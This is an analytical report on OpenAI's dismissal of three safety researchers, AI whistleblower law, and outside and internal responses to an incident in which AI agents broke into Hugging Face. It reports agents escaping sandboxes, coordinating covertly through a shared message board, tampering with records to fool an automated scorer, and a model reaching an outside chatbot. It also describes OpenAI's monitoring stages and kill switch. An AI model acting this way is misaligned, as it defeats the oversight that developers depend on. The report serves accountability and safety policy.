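OpenAI can point to its tolerance of public criticism. Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak, before his dismissal, had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. A company bent on silencing him would probably have objected to such posts earlier. The research leaders also agreed with the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor models, though agreeing is easy and does not explain the dismissals.

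The fact that all three were outspoken is weaker evidence that they were dismissed for their views than it seems. If a tenth of OpenAI's staff are outspoken about safety, three people dismissed at random would all be outspoken about one time in a thousand. But a search for staff who had contact with an outside safety researcher will mostly turn up the company's own safety researchers. If 60 per cent of them are outspoken, the chance rises to about 22 per cent, even if the investigators ignore everyone's opinions.

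Both sides could also be partly right. A company may discover a real breach of its rules and punish it more harshly because the person responsible has become a nuisance.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The best way to test whether OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext is to look at how it treated other staff who did the same things. As far as the public accounts show, the security team questioned more people than it dismissed. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but had never criticised the company, and were only given a warning, that would support the researchers. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had dismissed uncritical employees for similar conduct.

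It would also help to see the permission Balesni says he received and the version of the proposal he sent to Greenblatt, because anyone could then check whether the proposal stayed within the permission. OpenAI's rules on outside contacts, as they stood that summer, would show whether Korbak could have known that a Signal chat with an approved investigator was forbidden. Messages between the executives who made the decision would be better evidence of their motives than anything either side has said since. The vanished Signal messages might have cleared the researchers as easily as incriminated them.

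On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier inquiry, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring.

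A company can decline to answer a letter like this one, but a subpoena is harder to refuse. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders who have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, their committees could subpoena companies for answers to Casar's questions.

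California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could bring out internal messages about how managers handled warnings, but an employment lawsuit would be a more direct way to find out the truth about three dismissals.

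Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has brought such a lawsuit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that the company dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) adds that Kim joined when xAI had about thirty employees and reported directly to Elon Musk. These are one side's allegations. If the case reaches the point where each side must hand over documents, xAI may have to produce its messages about the dismissal. But many employment disputes settle before then or go to private arbitration, so the public may never see the evidence.

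### OpenAI's record since 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

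Altman said at the time that he had not known OpenAI's paperwork allowed it to cancel shares in this way. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the agreements. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov now works at Anthropic, a rival. A formal declaration carries more weight than an anonymous remark, but this one is still Markov's judgement of what Altman knew.

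In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that an internal investigation had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He says OpenAI told him when it later dismissed him that the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again. In his account, the leak was a safety planning document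 that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the secrets from a document before showing it to an outside researcher, which is a common way to get expert comments. In both cases OpenAI decided that the employee had broken its rules on information, and outsiders could not inspect the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Aschenbrenner's detailed story may have affected how OpenAI handled the later dismissals, because the explicit reason it gave him made the company look worse.

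In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also asked them not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

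That summer, a group of senators pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such rules itself. Press Herald (2024) reported that in August Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman what the company had changed in its employee agreements.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Here too, no supporting documents are public.

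### Channels inside the companies

Employees who want to avoid such a dispute can start with the company's reporting channel. OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Under the company's published policy on raising concerns, staff can instead go to a manager or to the human resources, legal or compliance team.

Anthropic set up a narrower channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks from its models. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the company might be breaking it. If the report concerned that officer, it could go to the board. In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns publicly. The channel did not cover concerns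 that the policy itself was too weak.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose code of conduct directs staff with concerns to a manager, human resources or the ethics and compliance office, which runs a helpline. Google designed this system for the whole company, so the person who receives a report about a model's hidden reasoning may know more about matters such as expense fraud than about AI.

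California law has made these systems more alike. SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to let certain safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report doesn't go to anyone it accuses.

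The safety teams at X apparently never learned what management made of their warnings about Grok, so a monthly update would have been useful to them. Managers could still disagree with a warning, but they would be less likely to lose track of it. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive or how many led to a change. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust a company's reporting channel enough to use it. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports his own office receives.

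### What the law protects

SB 53 also forbids retaliation, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same kind of role with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

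Few of the warnings about products described so far would qualify. Flattering answers from ChatGPT and violent pictures from Microsoft's Copilot Designer can hurt people, but hardly on that scale or in those ways. The two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring would have a better case if assessing such risks was part of their job.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her warning was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if the company also had other motives. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If Korbak sued and showed that his warnings probably contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI could no longer rely on a general reference to a breach of trust. But he would also have to persuade the court that his warnings about hidden reasoning described a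 specific danger of catastrophe, which might be difficult when the design had not yet hurt anyone.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. Employees can report internally or to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employee sues over retaliation, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Staff may go public if earlier reports brought no proper response, or if they reasonably fear an imminent danger to the public. In practice the directive is most useful to staff in EU offices. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could hardly count on it, and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London is also outside the EU.

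The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger AI poses to public safety. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

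Senator Chuck Grassley's office lists 22 groups that support the bill and wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

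| Law | Status in late 2026 | Reporting lawful but alarming behaviour | Sharing confidential material with an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Protects safety staff who reasonably fear a catastrophe and tell a manager or an authority | No protection |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for the AI Act | Protects staff only if they reasonably believe there is a breach | Usually no protection |
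| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Would protect staff if the company failed to respond to a specific danger | Evaluators are not among the listed recipients |

### Reporting alarming behaviour that breaks no law

Suppose a tester at an AI company sees agents on separate tasks leaving each other messages, as an OpenAI team did in May 2026. No law forbids such messages. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and two months later the company dismisses her.

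Under SB 53, her protection depends on her job and on how dangerous the messages reasonably seemed to her when she reported them. Notes about missing files would probably not be enough. If she had also seen agents break out onto the internet during a hacking test, she could argue that she feared a large cyberattack. The law therefore protects her best once the danger is obvious, which is later than when a warning does the most good. She might do better to argue that the company had violated SB 53 by breaking the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow.

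In the EU, she could similarly argue that ignoring her report might itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. She does not have to be right, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief. The American bill would suit her best because it covers a failure to respond to a specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

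### Sharing confidential material with an evaluator

Suppose a researcher believes that a new model design will hide dangerous reasoning, and sends the details to a specialist at an independent evaluation group without permission. None of the three laws is likely to protect him, because the specialist is neither a manager nor a public authority, and a private message is not a public disclosure. Federal trade secrets law shields employees who confidentially give secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover giving them to an evaluation group. The researcher would be safer sending the same document to the attorney general, whose office might have nobody able to understand it.

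Companies have good reasons to resist a general right to consult outsiders. The design of a new model may be worth billions, an evaluator's staff may later join a competitor, and a company cannot protect its secrets if every employee can choose whom to tell. The *Right to Warn* letter offered a partial answer by proposing a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A law could name approved evaluators as recipients and bind them to secrecy, but none of these three does.

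For now, staff need the company's permission to share information with outside organisations. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times. Its staff know what they may share, but the exception covers the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak most. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down its own rules so that nobody would have to guess. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

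OpenAI answered part of that request on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

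Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rules are clearer for employees than what they had in the summer, and they protect OpenAI from rumour. But an employee who is afraid of her managers cannot use this route confidentially, because the assessors have to involve the company before they can hear her full account.

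## Outside investigations and new escalation rules

OpenAI left the human decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in to a later review. For an outside inquiry, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They learned a great deal about the agents, but the inquiry's terms did not cover the decisions that let the tests continue.

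### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test encouraged the misbehaviour. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the repairs it planned.

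OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded late May, when the team saw the message board, but included the alert of 27 June, the outage and the restart on 7 July. The investigators could have asked a responder what the agents were doing on 27 June, but they had no mandate to ask why the test carried on. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

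The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, then to give them a fuller set of records. On the first two visits they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they had a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

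They could then test whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The return visits clearly made the findings more reliable, but they depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend them.

The investigators also could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they could not rule out deliberate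 deception.

### Redactions and future cooperation

Wijk and colleagues had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something was missing. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

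That statement is a useful safeguard because the investigators could have used it to signal a serious disagreement. However, it covers only what OpenAI deleted, not questions that were outside the agreed scope. Some of the marked redactions were substantial. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used.

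OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

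Few investigators would volunteer this, and the disclosure makes the rest of the report more credible, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter. The pressure comes more from the arrangement than from the people, because METR needs good relations with the companies it studies and any of them can refuse its next request. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

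### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Before the work at OpenAI began, METR had set out what it wanted and already had evidence that the Hugging Face case was not isolated. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or inventing results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

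The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause.

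To answer these questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. It also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that a narrower one might come first.

The proposal would go much deeper than the work at OpenAI, but mostly in the same direction. If investigators applied all of it to the Hugging Face case, they might retrain a version of the research model without the tasks in which agents had used the message board. If that version no longer looked for ways to contact other agents, they would have good evidence that leaving the board open had helped cause the break-in. But nothing in the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, requires anyone to ask why the team that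 saw the board in late May left it open.

Staff interviews might still produce the answer. A researcher explaining how a training run worked could mention that she had reported the odd messages and heard nothing back. The question about remedies also gives investigators a reason to ask about ignored warnings, because retraining a model does not change a company's habit of leaving alerts unresolved. But a company that agreed to an inquiry into its model could fairly object if interviewers started asking about its managers.

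METR understandably emphasises model behaviour, because its staff are experts in it and few other outsiders could do that part of the work. An organisational inquiry needs people who know how to take statements from employees, compare them with messages and minutes, and protect junior staff from reprisals. It could run alongside the technical investigation if someone were assigned to find out who first saw the behaviour, whom they told, and who could have stopped the work.

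### The Uber inquiry

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

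The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to step in, was looking at her phone. An investigation could have blamed only the software and the operator.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's self-driving division had contributed to the crash because it had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The agency attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests.

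Specific decisions support that judgement. The division had no safety department and nobody dedicated to assessing risk. Managers could watch recordings of the operators, but rarely did. The division had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Nobody can prove that a second operator would have saved Herzberg, but the connection is plain enough to count the cut as a causal factor. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, which would make somebody responsible for such risks.

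The NTSB has powers that METR lacks. It can subpoena documents and testimony, choose its own questions, and publish without a company's permission. It cannot fine anyone or force a company to follow its recommendations. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which partly removes the legal risk that may make companies cautious in their own postmortems.

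Investigators can examine an organisation and still say little about a particular warning. In December 2018 the news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had e-mailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the cars were routinely in accidents, usually because of the operators or the technology. The NTSB's findings deal with Uber's procedures and supervision, but none concerns how executives handled Miller's e-mail.

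### The Cruise inquiry

The second case began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how Cruise had dealt with regulators, the press and the public. They also hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the technical causes. In January 2024, Cruise published the report that Quinn Emanuel had written for the two companies' boards.

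The lawyers could not compel anyone to cooperate, but their client, Cruise, wanted answers and gave them more than 200,000 internal documents, including e-mails and chat messages. They also interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives had planned to show a video of the crash instead of describing it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection disrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

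Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also said Cruise had fundamentally misunderstood its duty to be open with the government and the public. None of the AI company postmortems discussed so far contains similar criticism.

Clients can limit such an inquiry in less obvious ways, because they choose the lawyers, set the questions, pay the bill and decide whether to publish. Quinn Emanuel focused on what Cruise did after the crash and said less about how the company had judged the taxi safe to operate. It also concluded that the evidence did not establish that leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission seems to conflict with the firm's conclusion, although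 the prosecutors had more time and could compel witnesses.

| Inquiry | Who set the questions | Access | Control over publication | Organisational findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | The investigators and OpenAI | Data OpenAI supplied, and nine researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information | None, because the subject was out of scope |
| NTSB on Uber | The NTSB | Subpoenas if necessary | The NTSB | Weak risk assessment and supervision, arising from an inadequate safety culture |
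| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | The companies that hired it | Internal documents and voluntary interviews | The clients | Poor leadership and coordination, and hostility to regulators |

The Cruise case shows that an inquiry without legal powers can identify organisational causes if the company asks it to. Cruise had a strong reason to ask, since it could not carry passengers in California until regulators trusted it again. OpenAI was also under pressure in August 2026, including from state attorneys general, but it still had permission to operate. Investigators most need subpoena power when a company has no such reason to cooperate.

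### Standing access for evaluators

Both car inquiries started after someone was badly hurt. An evaluator who already has access to a company might hear about a problem sooner. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Sharing is therefore the default at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI the Hugging Face investigators received what the company agreed to supply for a single inquiry.

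Under those terms, an employee could probably tell METR that a manager had dismissed a concern about a launch, since that is not a design secret. This access makes it easier to start an investigation of the organisation, but it does not oblige anyone to carry one out. An evaluator who mainly tests models may treat the employee's account as background, and the public will learn of it only if the evaluator is allowed to publish it and chooses to.

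### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour, which the company is adding to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol's triggers are graded by severity, and each level will have a set response. Examples of triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and bypassing another company's security controls.

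OpenAI says the protocol will also clarify who may pause or end the affected work, isolate systems, impose other restrictions, arrange to notify outsiders and approve a restart. These commitments appear under the heading "Changes made", but most of the verbs are in the future tense, and OpenAI was still developing the triggers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days before the technical report, describes an escalation rule that was already in use. When monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.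 For Astra, the more capable model OpenAI was then preparing, it covers all use with tools.

This rule requires staff to show that an alert is false before the work may continue. The Columbia board wanted NASA to place the burden of proof the same way.

Under the new rules, the response on 27 June should have been different. The responders had found agents on separate runs using a shared message board, which matches one of the triggers almost exactly. They had confirmed the activity, so they could not have called the alert false. But they might have argued that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so it matters whether "false positive" means that nothing happened or that what happened was harmless. They would have stopped the test under the first meaning but might have let it run under the second.

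After the alert of 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. If they had met the rule's 30-minute limit, they would have started about five hours earlier.

A pause rule helps less with the decision to restart. The tests had already stopped by 7 July, when someone approved restarting them, two days after responders had found that agents controlled an internal server. Half an hour may be enough to decide on a pause, but it is too short to learn how agents took over a server. The promised rule on who may approve a restart will therefore matter at least as much as the 30-minute limit, especially if that person must first hear from everyone who investigated earlier alerts.

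OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate output. Pauses also delay research. Suppose the software pages staff 100 times a month and they clear 95 of the alerts within the time limit. The other five each stop an experiment. Researchers who dislike these interruptions will want more alerts cleared, and the easiest way to do that is to lower the standard for calling an alert false. Fewer pauses could then mean either that the models are behaving better or that staff have become less strict. OpenAI could find out which by having other staff re-examine a sample of cleared alerts.

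Like OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, the new rules are triggered by a model's actions, so they would not have helped the two employees who reportedly e-mailed executives about weak monitoring.

### The October replay and the September escape

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a test of its improved monitoring. It replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, and the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, Business Today reports. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

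The system works in stages. Detectors that need little computing power first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They are set to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. A random 5 per cent of the traffic they do not flag also goes to the next stage, in case they have missed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. In that stage, another model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something, an investigating agent goes through the whole transcript before the system decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were switched off during the original tests.

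The replay is better evidence than OpenAI's August claim that such a system would have raised the alarm, because OpenAI has now run the system on the records. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody independent has published a check of the result. Its engineers also built the system after studying the same incident. Testing a detector on the case that inspired it is a reasonable minimum, but a good result is weaker evidence that it would catch the next escape, which may look different.

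The replay also begins with an escape in July and therefore omits the sighting in May, the alert in June and the restart. It records what the agents did, so it cannot show what a responder would have decided after receiving the page.

A real escape in September came closer to testing that. During a training run, a model exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. The response was much faster than in the summer.

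The run then went on for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that someone eventually shut it down by hand. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". An alert about an escape onto the internet would presumably belong to the most serious class. If so, the run lasted about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allowed.

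The rule made a pause the default, but the people on duty were apparently unsure whether it was up to them to act. Staff who expect a machine to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run is safe because it is still going. Detection took a quarter of an hour and the reviewer was prompt, so most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem, and a faster alert would have saved very little time.

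OpenAI responded by building a central system called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that generates a model's output checks with Control Room before it continues. If someone has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission. The model cannot resist because the check happens outside the job. NDTV reports that the order takes at most 35 seconds to halt the job's progress.

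This deals with one cause of the September delay, since responders can now stop a run quickly once they decide to. It does not affect whether they decide to stop, which was what mattered on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI has also moved formal decisions earlier in a model's development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like the 30-minute rule, a safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

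OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board, which does not commit it to a review by the group. It matters a great deal to staff with doubts whether the reviewers see objections as well as test results. A safety case that doesn't have to record who objected and why could hide a disagreement, as the analysis of Bard's risks at Google may have done.

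### What the law requires

A company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient. Laws on AI incidents are harder to escape, but most deal with whether and how quickly a company reports an incident. The rules for passing warnings between governments are also undeveloped. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) states that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposes a common framework.

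California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to identify a root cause.

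The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or the company loses control of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents tampered with their own records, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they did so to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

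SB 53 covers preparation for incidents in more detail. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they respond to critical incidents and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule into that document, a failure like the one in September could expose it to this penalty. The threat of a penalty gives the law some force over escalation, but it may also tempt companies to keep their published promises vague.

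New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments agreed when the governor signed it, closely follows the Californian law. The main difference for incidents is that companies must report them sooner, within 72 hours. This alerts officials earlier, but few companies could explain in three days why their managers had ignored a previous warning. Neither state requires a fuller account of causes afterwards.

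The European Union comes closest to requiring one. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed it. A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

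This timetable resembles the two-stage approach that would suit company postmortems, with basic facts first and causes later. The code also calls for a root cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. An investigator could interpret "failure of the safeguards" broadly enough to include an on-call decision to let a test run, or could describe only the prompt, the output and a filter that did not work.

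A different part of the code covers organisational factors, and it comes closer than any other rule considered here to addressing how companies treat warnings. Companies that sign the code promise to make clear who is responsible for managing serious risks, to give those people enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions, anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on.

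| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Root cause | Not required | Not required | Required, with the emphasis on the model and its safeguards |
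| Independent audit of the company | Not required | Not required | Not required, though outside evaluators must test some models |
| Organisational factors | Published governance arrangements | Published governance arrangements | Responsibilities, resources and risk culture, separately from incident reports |

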